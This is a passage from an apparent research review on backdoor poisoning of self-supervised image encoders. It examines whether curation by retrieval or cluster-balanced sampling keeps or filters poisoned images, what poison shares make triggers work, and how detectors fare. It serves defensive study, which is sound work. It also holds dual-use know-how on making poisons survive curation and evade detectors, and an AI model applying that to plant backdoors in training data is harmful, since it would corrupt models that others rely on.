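*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) sets cluster quotas with another rule that also increases the number of samples from small clusters. Setting the rule's scaling factor to 1 reproduces random sampling. At large values, small clusters almost disappear, which the paper compares to the effect of aggressive near-duplicate removal on rare subjects. A small cluster of poisoned images would almost disappear at those values too, along with rare clean images.

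### Gains on rare subjects

Most of the evidence from web images is test scores. Vo and colleagues trained the same large vision transformer on the whole pool and on several balanced selections from it, typically of 100 million images. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and scores on three harder tests. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, iNaturalist 2018 covers plant and animal species with very unequal numbers of photographs, and the Oxford test measures how well a model retrieves pictures of the same landmark.

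| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2018 | Oxford landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 82.8 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 14.3 |
| Balanced, one level of clusters | 83.9 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 16.3 |
| Balanced, four levels | 84.7 | 66.4 | 75.7 | 32.1 |
| Four levels, cap at the top level only | 84.4 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 18.3 |
| Four levels, no resampling | 84.4 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 26.2 |
| Four levels, random starting centres | 83.0 | 47.7 | 69.0 | 25.4 |

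Four-level balancing added 1.9 points on ImageNet, 9.8 on iNaturalist and 19.5 on ImageNet-A. The larger gains on the last two are consistent with rare subjects making up more of the training data after balancing, since ImageNet mostly tests common objects.

Some of the gain may not come from balancing. One level of k-means gives clusters of roughly equal size, so taking the same number of images from each should be close to drawing 100 million images at random. Yet that selection beat the whole pool by 11.1 points on ImageNet-A. Comparing one level with four measures the effect of balancing better, because the target size stays the same. Going from one level to four added 8.4 points on ImageNet-A, 5.6 on iNaturalist and 15.8 on Oxford landmarks, but only 0.8 on ImageNet.

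Applying the cap only at the top level lowered the Oxford test score by 13.8 points and the iNaturalist score by about one. Photographs of one landmark probably fall inside a large cluster of buildings, where only caps at the lower levels of the hierarchy can protect them. The same would be true of a group of poisoned images inside a large subject such as dogs.

Random starting centres removed nearly all of the gain on ImageNet-A, which fits the earlier argument that k-means++ helps small, isolated groups get their own clusters. Skipping k-means++ to save computation would probably give isolated poisons less of an advantage, but the encoder would also lose most of the benefit of balancing.

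### Fewer images, seen more often

With the same training budget, an encoder sees each image in a smaller corpus more often, and this repetition can change the scores even if the balance stays the same. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of subset size from that of balance on one large dataset. They trained encoders with iBOT, a student-teacher method closely related to DINOv2, on the 51 million satellite images of the Maxar collection, on a random 750,000 of them, and on 750,000 chosen by the method of Vo and colleagues. They classified each test image by a vote among its nearest labelled neighbours. The table gives the average accuracy over six land-use and similar tasks.

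| Images shown in training, repeats included | All 51 million | Random 750,000 | Balanced 750,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 90.15 | 92.02 | 91.87 |
| 100 million | 89.76 | 92.51 | 92.57 |
| 200 million | 89.12 | 92.24 | 92.33 |
| 400 million | 88.53 | 92.10 | 92.02 |

The balanced and random subsets both beat the full collection, but the balanced subset did no better than the random one. When the researchers trained a logistic-regression classifier on the embeddings instead, the balanced subset did 0.6 to 0.9 points worse than the random one over the same range of budgets. They used a single training seed, so the differences of about 0.1 points in the table could easily be noise.

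The balanced subset must still differ considerably from the random one. The researchers used 50,000 clusters at the finest level, with about 1,000 images each, and kept an average of 15 from each. The enrichment factor can be at most 68. If such a change in composition barely affects accuracy, an unchanged score would not show that the shares of rare groups had stayed the same.

Vo and colleagues also trained an encoder on a balanced half of 18 million satellite images. It predicted tree height better than an encoder trained on all of them, with an average r² (the fraction of the variation that the predictions explain) of 0.61 compared with 0.51. They did not train on a random half, so some of the gain may come from using fewer images.

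Web photographs seem less sensitive to this. Models trained on random subsets of a quarter or more of YFCC15M's 14.8 million photographs scored within half a point of one another at the largest training budget. On ImageNet, which has little redundancy, halving the number of images lowered the score by 4.65 points at 100 million presentations. Vo and colleagues' large gains on web images are therefore unlikely to come mainly from repetition, though nobody has run their experiment with a random subset as the control.

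For a fixed number of presentations, the encoder sees each image in a smaller training set more often, including any poisoned ones. At 400 million presentations, an image in the 750,000-image subset comes up about 530 times, compared with eight times in the full collection. Encoders trained on the small Maxar subsets gained accuracy quickly and then levelled off. An encoder trained on one-sixteenth of Ego4D, a collection of first-person video frames, was still improving at 400 million presentations, while one trained on all of ImageNet got slightly worse after 100 million. These results are for clean images, so they don't show whether a trigger's effect keeps growing with repetition, levels off or fades.

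### What retrieval favours

Vo and colleagues also built a corpus by retrieving 100 million neighbours of ImageNet-1k photographs from their pool, about 78 per seed, and trained a larger model on it. The model scored 86.1% on ImageNet, against 85.7% for balanced sampling and 85.0% for the whole pool. But it did worse than the whole pool on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles (65.1% against 67.1%), and on Paris landmarks (65.7 against 75.6). ImageNet-1k has few landmarks, and an encoder that sees fewer of them learns less about them. The result fits the prediction that retrieval drops images far from every seed.

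The comparison in the DINOv3 paper points the same way with a wider set of seeds. Siméoni and colleagues trained one model on each kind of data for 200,000 steps:

| Test | Raw pool | Balanced clusters | Retrieval | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 80.1 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet, trained classifier | 84.8 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| ObjectNet | 70.3 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
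| iNaturalist 2021 | 70.1 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Paris landmarks | 63.3 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 85.9 |

In Siméoni and colleagues' comparison, retrieval gave larger gains than balanced sampling on ImageNet and species, while balanced sampling did better on ObjectNet and landmarks. Their retrieval beat the raw pool by 19.4 points on Paris landmarks, whereas Vo and colleagues' retrieval fell 9.9 points below its raw pool. The choice of seeds probably explains the difference. DINOv2's seeds included a large landmark dataset and the many species of ImageNet-22k, and Siméoni and colleagues may have used similar ones. The two pools also differ, so this explanation is an inference.

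Repetition cannot explain why the balanced data did better here. If the runs used the usual 4,096 images per step, each drew about 820 million images, fewer than half of the 1,689 million in the balanced corpus and about 5% of the raw pool. Hardly any image would have been used twice in either run. The size of the retrieved corpus is unpublished, so repetition may have contributed to its scores.

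The first row of scores is the most relevant to an attacker who targets an ImageNet category, because a nearest-neighbour test depends directly on how well the encoder arranges images of those categories. Retrieval improved that score by 3.9 points, while balanced sampling lowered it by 0.7. This pattern would be expected if retrieval added many more images like ImageNet's and balancing did not. Retrieval would then also add poisons that resemble those images. The mixture had the best score on every test, so engineers have a reason to use both methods.

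### How poisons may differ from rare honest images

Clean images of a rare subject, such as an uncommon beetle, come from many photographers and vary in pose, light and background, so they can occupy several small clusters, each with its own quota. Poisoned images might be much more alike and share a single cluster, or less alike if the trigger is too small to make different photographs similar to the encoder. Carlini and Terzis measured high similarity between triggered images, but this doesn't show which case applies during curation, because their encoder had already trained on the poisons and a curation encoder normally has not.

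The rare groups in these studies are also large compared with the number of images an attacker might poison. The smallest top-level clusters in the pathology data held about 56,000 tiles, and iNaturalist scores average over thousands of species. A sampler could increase the share of those clusters and raise iNaturalist scores, yet still lose a group of a hundred images. Shortcuts in the clustering make this more likely. *SigLino* (2025), for example, built a balanced set of 200 million images from 2.3 billion, but clustered only a random billion and assigned the rest to clusters afterwards. Only about 43 of every hundred poisoned images would have been in that sample and able to influence the cluster centres.

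The choice of curation encoder may matter most. When Vo and colleagues replaced their ImageNet-trained curation encoder with one trained on the raw pool, without changing the pool or the sampling rules, the score on iNaturalist 2018 fell from 75.7 to 63.0, below the 65.9 achieved with no selection. The score on ImageNet-A fell from 66.4 to 39.6. The two encoders evidently grouped the same images differently, so curation increased the share of different images. Training on ImageNet teaches an encoder to distinguish bird species but does little to teach it to detect a coloured square in a corner.

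Visible features are also a poor guide to which images an encoder will group together. Chen and colleagues grouped their tiles by measurable properties such as cell colour, texture and shape, and compared these groups with the clusters from the embeddings. The agreement was 7.7% on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100% is a perfect match. Finding out whether a particular trigger would put images in a separate cluster therefore requires running those images through the curation encoder.

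## What poisoning experiments show about where poisons lie and what share they need

A short search of recent preprints found no study that put poisoned images through seed-set retrieval or balanced sampling and counted how many reached the corpus, though one may exist. In the attack experiments described here, the researchers placed the poisons directly in the training set, so all of them survived. The survival calculations had to assume where poisoned images lie among ordinary ones in embedding space and how much an encoder's behaviour changes with their share, and these experiments provide some evidence on both.

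### The closest experiments

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) comes closest to testing selection. Its method picks a small part of a training set by scoring how uncertain a model is about each image. In one test, a simulated attacker chose poisons that look informative under this score. Their scores still did not come close to those of informative clean images, and the method extracted a clean subset. The score does not use seeds or clusters, so the result does not carry over to the DINOv2 or DINOv3 pipelines.

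Other recent papers filter a finished dataset. *TraceGuard* (2026) removes poisoned image-text pairs before training, and discusses large-scale selection and balancing only as related work. Gupta and Passerone warn that DINOv2's retrieval can pick up poisoned images, but they built their test images from existing datasets.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, name DINOv2 among the models at risk from unreviewed web images, but their experiments use much smaller datasets and no selection step.

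### How far a patch moves an image

Like a typical curation encoder, the clean encoders that Saha and colleagues trained for comparison had never seen a poison. On ImageNet-100, their 100-category subset of ImageNet, pasting the coloured square onto every test image lowered classification accuracy only a little:

| Encoder trained on clean data | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on patched images |
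|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 62.2% | 57.5% |
| BYOL | 72.9% | 66.4% |
| MSF | 67.5% | 63.0% |

All three methods train by matching views of an image. The classifier had a tenth of the labels.

A clean encoder therefore usually keeps a patched photograph in its original category. A photograph of a Rottweiler with a square pasted on it would probably stay near other Rottweilers, where searches from ImageNet's seed photographs can find it. But sorting images into 100 categories is a coarse test, and by the earlier calculation, a drop in similarity too small to change an image's category could still sharply cut its chance of being retrieved.

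Saha and colleagues also plotted embeddings of 500 clean test images from ten categories and 50 test images with the trigger. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. In the plot for the clean encoder, the triggered images are spread almost evenly. They would have formed a clump if the square had dominated their embeddings. This supports the case in which patched images stay scattered among ordinary ones, and balanced sampling keeps both at about the same rate.

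However, this evidence is limited to one plot of 50 images from a small network (ResNet-18), and the images are triggered test images, not the poisons themselves. A large curation encoder such as DINOv2 may be more or less sensitive to a small square than ResNet-18 is.

### When a trigger would create its own cluster

The attack called CTRL uses a faint pattern spread over the whole image instead of a patch. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain it with a simple model of the embedding. Let f(x) be the embedding of a clean image x and f(r) that of the trigger r. The embedding of the image with the trigger is then roughly a mixture

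f(x with r) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. Li and colleagues use the model to explain the attack, but it also has a consequence for clustering. For two poisons made from images x₁ and x₂, the difference between the embeddings is

(1 − α) (f(x₁) − f(x₂))

So the trigger multiplies the distances between poisons by 1 − α and moves the group a fraction α of the way towards f(r). The poisons stay among the clean images they came from when α is small and form a tight group elsewhere when α is large.

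Suppose that two Rottweiler photographs have an average cosine similarity of 0.6, that all embeddings have length 1, and that the trigger's embedding, f(r), is unrelated to those of Rottweilers. A typical Rottweiler then lies 0.63 from the centre of its breed, and f(r) lies 1.26 from that centre. The poisons' centre is as far from the breed's centre as a typical Rottweiler only when α, the trigger's share of the embedding, reaches one half. The 0.6 is invented, and k-means could separate a large group of poisons at a somewhat smaller α. Still, a trigger that supplies half of a clean encoder's embedding should harm classification far more than the square did in Saha and colleagues' test.

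In Gupta and Passerone's t-SNE plots of ImageBind embeddings, by contrast, altered photographs are clearly separate from unaltered ones. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, or about 25 of 255 brightness levels, assuming the usual 0-to-1 scale. A curation encoder that separated images this clearly could put the altered ones in their own clusters, and balanced sampling would increase those clusters' share of the data if they were small.

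Some triggers may also move an image towards the target category in an encoder that was never trained on poisons. Chen, Gui and colleagues tested BLTO, an attack that makes its trigger with a trained generator. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, it succeeded about 99% of the time. They report that the trigger still succeeds 80 to 90% of the time without poisoned training, because it contains strong features of the target category. If the curation encoder also responded to those features, retrieval would be a poor filter for such images. By contrast, their own trigger sent images to the target category at about the rate of chance in the clean encoders for which they report figures.

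### Poisons that start out as a tight group

*How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who has no labels and so cannot pick out all the Rottweilers. The attacker instead uses an encoder trained without labels on clean data to choose images that resemble one another and differ from the rest. Curation pipelines use the same kind of encoder, so these are the only poisons in this section whose positions are known in roughly the space that curation uses, though only before the trigger is added.

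On ImageNet-100, the attacker chose 0.6% of the training images (about 700) to poison, and 99.7% of them came from a single category. With a simpler selection method based on k-means clusters, 94.3% came from a single category, and with random selection, 1.7% did. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, the shares were 90.4% for the attacker's main method, 86.9% for the k-means method and 10.7% for random selection. A t-SNE plot for CIFAR-10 shows the chosen images close together and away from the others.

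The attack depends on choosing images that are both similar to one another and distant from the rest, at least on ImageNet-100. With an encoder trained by SimCLR, another method that matches views, the classifier assigned 74.5% of triggered test images from other categories to the target category. This success rate fell to 1.8% when the attacker chose images only for their similarity to one another, and only 39% of those images came from one category. It was 3.3% when the attacker considered only distance from the rest.

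Balanced sampling would keep such a tight, isolated group whole only if it were small, and a dense subject in a web pool might have many thousands of images. Wang and colleagues' attacker also acts after any selection has taken place, by adding poisons to a complete copy of someone else's dataset and republishing it.

The experiments also show that k-means clusters can be unstable. Splitting CIFAR-10 into ten clusters produced clusters of 2,000 to more than 10,000 images. In most of ten runs, the cluster that the attacker would use came largely from one category, but in some the largest category made up only about 20%. The overlap between poison sets that the attacker chose with different encoders ranged from zero to 74%. Two engineers who cluster the same pool could therefore isolate different images, even with similar settings.

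### How training on poisons rearranges the space

Most published plots of poisons come from encoders that were trained on them, and these look quite different from plots made with encoders that were not. In Saha and colleagues' plot for the poisoned encoder, the 50 triggered test images lie close to the target category, whatever they show.

Li and colleagues measured this closeness by adding the CTRL trigger to 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each among altered copies of clean images, and counting the neighbours from the target category. As they made the trigger stronger, the fraction of neighbours from that category rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack's success rate rose and fell in the same way, but at slightly higher trigger strengths.

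They also prove a lower bound that fits the rise and fall. Under their assumptions, the average similarity between triggered images from other categories and clean images of the target category is at least

α − ε / (2(1 − α))

where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.1, the bound is highest at an α of about 0.78 and drops below zero just before 0.95. A falling lower bound does not by itself mean that the similarity falls, so the measured neighbours are the better evidence. Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger that is too strong dominates the embedding and separates triggered images from the target category. A strong trigger is also the case in which poisons would most easily form their own cluster during curation. If the two go together, some poisons that balanced sampling favours would make a weaker attack. But the measurements come from an encoder trained on the poisons, and nobody has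 checked whether a clean curation encoder reaches that point at the same trigger strength.

The evidence is mixed on whether poisons stand apart from clean images after training. Chen, Gui and colleagues designed Noisy Alignment to make the encoder discard everything in a triggered image except the trigger. Their t-SNE plots for ImageNet-100 show poisons that remain separable from clean images late in training. Yet activation clustering, which looks for a category that splits into clean and poisoned parts, failed to detect both CTRL and Noisy Alignment on CIFAR-10. It uses the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the next. In both papers, the attacked category scored lower than some clean ones, even though Li and colleagues, who tested CTRL, gave the detector the labels it needs.

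Another detector, SCAn, looks for statistical irregularities in the embeddings. It found 28% of the CTRL images while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the clean ones. When the same researchers used a patch attack on an encoder trained with labels, it found 97% of the poisoned images. Images from a self-supervised attack seem to mix with the target category much more thoroughly than images from a supervised one.

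These results would apply to curation if the curation encoder had trained on poisons. If poisons sharing one trigger had damaged DINOv2, any picture with that trigger might have landed near the target category's seeds when engineers selected data for DINOv3. There is no sign that this has happened.

### The same attack in four papers

The success rates need some care, because four papers report very different results for much the same patch attack on ImageNet-100:

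| Source | Poison share | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 0.5% | – | 9% | 29% |
| Li and colleagues | 1% | 10% | – | 8% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues | 0.5% | 34% | 51% | 70% |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.6% | 54% and 75% | – | – |

The fractions in the first row are the average numbers of misclassified images over ten target categories, 461 and 1,442, divided by the 4,950 test images from other categories. Wang and colleagues' two figures are for two target categories.

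With BYOL, the success rate ranges from 8% to 70%, and the lowest rate occurs at the highest poison share. The papers differ in image size, training length and how they train the classifier. Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, while Chen, Gui and colleagues lengthened the training to 300 passes through the data.

Results for CTRL differ in the other direction. Li and colleagues report success rates of 20 to 39% on ImageNet-100 at a poison share of 1%. At 0.5%, Chen, Gui and colleagues found at most 4.7%. They attribute CTRL's weakness to blurring, one of the routine alterations used to make the two views. On CIFAR-10, its success with SimCLR rose from 22% to 81% without the blur. A poison can therefore reach the corpus and still have little effect because the training recipe destroys the trigger.

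The choice of target matters about as much. In Saha and colleagues' ten BYOL runs, all at a poison share of 0.5%, the number of misclassified images ranged from 289 (6%) for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 (74%) for gas masks. Counting only the images assigned to the target category can miss damage. With MSF and Rottweiler as the target, the classifier assigned only 14 patched images to the target category, but accuracy on patched images was 15 points lower than with the clean encoder. The classifier evidently put many of them in other wrong categories.

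None of the four papers tests DINOv2's training method. The nearest result is Wang and colleagues' test of DINO, an earlier student-teacher method from which DINOv2 takes much of its design. With 0.6% of the training images poisoned, their attack succeeded 55% of the time. But the DINO encoder classified only 44% of clean images correctly, compared with 61 to 71% for the other encoders, so it was probably poorly trained.

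### What a tenfold change in share does

Within a single paper the conditions stay fixed, so the effect of the poison share is easier to see:

| Attack | Training set and method | Lower share | Success | Higher share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 0.05% | none | 0.5% | 9% |
| Patch | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 9% | 1% | 34% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 0.1% | about 24% | 1% | 85% |
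| CTRL | CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 0.1% | 12% | 1% | 69% |
| Choice without labels | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 2% | over 50% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 0.2% | over 50% | 0.5% | 85% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. "None" means the number of errors was almost the same as with a clean encoder. Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the two datasets with 100 categories. The 24% is the 85% reported at the higher share minus the 61-point gain that Li and colleagues state.

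Increasing the share of poisoned images tenfold takes the patch attack from no effect to a weak one, and takes CTRL from occasional success to success on most images. Doubling the share in the patch attack nearly quadrupled its success. The calculated ceilings on enrichment are between 6 and 10 for DINOv2's retrieval and DINOv3's balanced sampling, so enrichment at those levels could determine whether an attack works. Cutting the share to a tenth could also make a working attack fail.

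This holds only if the poisons' share falls in the tested range. An attacker with 17,000 images in a pool of 17 billion has a share of 0.0001%. A tenfold increase would bring it to 0.001%, which is one-fiftieth of the 0.05% share at which the patch attack had no effect.

The stated shares also need checking against the counts, since two of the papers contain errors as large as the effect being studied. Li and colleagues describe 100 of 50,000 images as 0.5%, but the share is 0.2%. Chen, Gui and colleagues give a share of 0.5% for about 2,500 poisons in CIFAR-10, which would be 5%. They probably copied the practice of poisoning half of the target category. If so, their CIFAR-10 results come from ten times the stated share.

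### Share of the dataset, share of the category or number of images

In these datasets, poisons can be a small share of the training set but a large share of the target category. In Saha and colleagues' test, poisoning 0.5% of the training set meant poisoning half of the Rottweiler images, and poisoning 1% meant poisoning all of them. It is not obvious which of the two shares makes the attack work, and by the earlier calculations curation can change them separately.

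Some results suggest that poisons can succeed without dominating the category. CTRL at 0.1% of CIFAR-10 is 50 images, or 1% of the category, and it roughly doubled the rate expected from guessing. Saha and colleagues also poisoned a tenth of the images in each of ten cat categories, or 0.1% of a training set that included all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Five of the ten categories to which the classifier most often wrongly assigned patched images were cats, and Egyptian cat received 1,538 images. The encoder seems to have linked the trigger with cats in general, so poisons need not share a breed, or a cluster, to reinforce one another.

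Scattering poisons over all the images is much less effective. When Saha and colleagues put the trigger on a random 5% of all images, accuracy on patched images fell by about 5 points. They call this a much smaller drop than in the targeted attack, though their averages for MoCo v2 show a targeted drop of 4.5 points. By those averages, the random attack needed ten times as many poisons for about the same loss of accuracy, and it did not steer images towards any one category.

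The attack's success also depends on more than the number of poisoned images. Poisoning every Rottweiler in the full ImageNet takes about 1,300 images, the same number as poisoning a whole category of ImageNet-100, but they make up a share of the training set ten times smaller, at 0.1%. The classifier then assigned 1,013 patched images to Rottweilers, or 2% of the test images from other categories, compared with 52 images for the clean encoder. The average on ImageNet-100 was 34%. The smaller share appears to have weakened the attack, but the full ImageNet also contains many more dog breeds. The five categories that gained the most images were all dogs, so some of the attack's effect went to other breeds.

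Saha and colleagues suggest that in a much larger dataset an attacker might need only a few hundred poisons, because even a low share would be a large number of images. They did not test this, and their comparison of the two ImageNet versions gives it little support. The largest training set in any of these experiments has about 1.3 million images, less than a thousandth of DINOv3's balanced corpus, so nobody knows whether the share or the number of poisons would matter at that scale.

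Poisons can appear a similar number of times in two training runs but make up very different shares of the images shown. In Chen, Gui and colleagues' ImageNet-100 experiments, about 650 poisons shown over 300 passes through the data give 195,000 presentations, or 0.5% of the 39 million in all. In DINOv3's balanced part, a group of poisons that filled the average quota of one top-level cluster would hold about 68,000 images. If the encoder saw each one twice, poisons would appear about 136,000 times, roughly 70% as often as in the experiments, but among billions of other images.

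### Whether repetition strengthens the trigger

Chen, Gui and colleagues tracked the success of CorruptEncoder, which also relies on the trigger and the target category appearing together, over the course of training. In three trials on ImageNet-100, its success rate reached 60 to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data, then often declined. At the end of training it was 55% with MoCo v2 and 20% with BYOL. CTRL showed a similar trend on CIFAR-10.

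They suspect that the part of the training objective that spreads embeddings apart gradually weakens the link between trigger and target. If so, extra repetition in a smaller corpus would not necessarily help an attacker. However, DINOv3 sees each image in its balanced part at most about twice, and the decline in these trials began much later. With so few views per image, more repetition might still strengthen the trigger.

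Li and colleagues' results suggest that which poisons survive could matter as well as how many. They compared poisoning images chosen at random, images close to the centre of the category, and images close to the centres of several clusters within it. On CIFAR-10, the random choice gave the strongest attack with all three training methods. With SimCLR, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 57% for images near the category's centre. A sampler that takes the images nearest to each centre, as Hummel and colleagues' does, might therefore pass on a less effective set of poisons than a random draw of equal size.

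On CIFAR-100, none of the three selection rules was consistently best. The dataset has 500 training images per category, and a 1% share is also 500 images, so every rule would have picked the whole category and the results should hardly have differed. Success rates still differed by up to 30 points. If the poisons came from the ordinary training images, that gap is noise between runs, and the differences on CIFAR-10 are less certain too.

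### Detectors that search a training set

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues introduced PatchSearch in 2023 to detect poisoned images in self-supervised learning. According to Gupta and Passerone, it clusters image patches by the features of an encoder trained on the suspect data, scores the clusters for signs of a trigger and removes the suspicious images. Engineers then train a second encoder on the remaining images. Gupta and Passerone note that PatchSearch works only for visible patches.

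Two papers tested it on ImageNet-100 with very different results. Wang and colleagues found that it cut the success of the standard patch attack to 1.7%, and that of their own two attacks to about 2.4%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 61%. Before the defence, the success rates with SimCLR had been between 40% and 75%. Chen, Gui and colleagues tried it against Noisy Alignment:

| | MoCo v2 | SimSiam |
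|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 38,710 | 28,666 |
| Fraction of the poisons found | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Poisons among the removed images | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Attack success without the defence | 84.8% | 97.1% |
| Attack success with the defence | 61.0% | 77.1% |

For MoCo v2, PatchSearch discarded about 30% of the training set to remove about 300 poisons. Because it also discarded so many clean images, the poisons' share fell only from 0.5% to about 0.38%, an enrichment factor of roughly 0.8. The attack's success fell by about a quarter. PatchSearch seems to find poisons when the trigger stands out in many similar patches, and it may miss them when the poisons are more complex images.

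PatchSearch also needs a complete training run before it can start. That is practical for 130,000 images and a small network, but takes a great deal of compute for an encoder with 7 billion parameters. Engineers could train a small encoder on a sample of the corpus instead, though the sample might contain too few poisons for the encoder to learn the trigger.

Other detectors also did worse on larger images. DeDe, which judges individual images, scored 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on ImageNet-100 at separating Noisy Alignment's images from clean ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

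Detection looks easier when the images have captions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) uses the local neighbourhood of each embedding to find poisons in CC3M, a dataset of three million captioned images. It reports near-perfect detection within 15 minutes on four GPUs. It also describes unintentional backdoors in web-crawled datasets, which popular open models have already learned. Seed-set retrieval and cluster-balanced sampling could favour or remove these too, but there is no count of how many survive.

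A different defence leaves the poisons in place and tries to clean the encoder. Saha and colleagues trained a second encoder to imitate a poisoned one, using only clean images. With a clean set a quarter of the size of the training data, the average number of patched images assigned to the target category fell from 1,683 to 38, and accuracy on clean images fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With a clean set 5% of the size of the training data, accuracy was 32.1%. Chen, Gui and colleagues report a similar result for the Noisy Alignment attack, whose success rate fell below 1% with a significant loss of accuracy. Engineers with trusted seed datasets would already have clean images for this defence, although the seeds cover only part of what a web corpus contains.

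### The detector for curated data

Gupta and Passerone designed their ImageBind-based detector to check curated datasets before training. They tested it on 176,200 images: 26,000 photographs from ten ImageNet categories, two collections of face pictures (10,000 and 140,000 images, each half altered), and 200 images with two further kinds of alteration. Of the detectors they compared, the support vector machine did best on all three large sets. On the 200 images, the detectors did well against the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step, but less well against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a classifier. This weakness could matter for curated data, where poisons may differ only slightly from clean images.

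None of the images had passed through a curation pipeline. No encoder was trained on them either, so it is unknown whether the images would harm one. The classifier also needs examples of the alteration in advance, which a defender would rarely have. Gupta and Passerone plan a version that learns from only one class of images.

The tests also use an unrealistic share of altered images. Half of the images in the large sets were altered, whereas a web corpus might contain one poison in 100,000 images. At that rate, a detector that found every poison and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean images would discard about 100 clean images for each poison. In a corpus of 142 million images, it would remove 1,420 poisons and about 142,000 clean images, which is a small loss if the detector works on real triggers.
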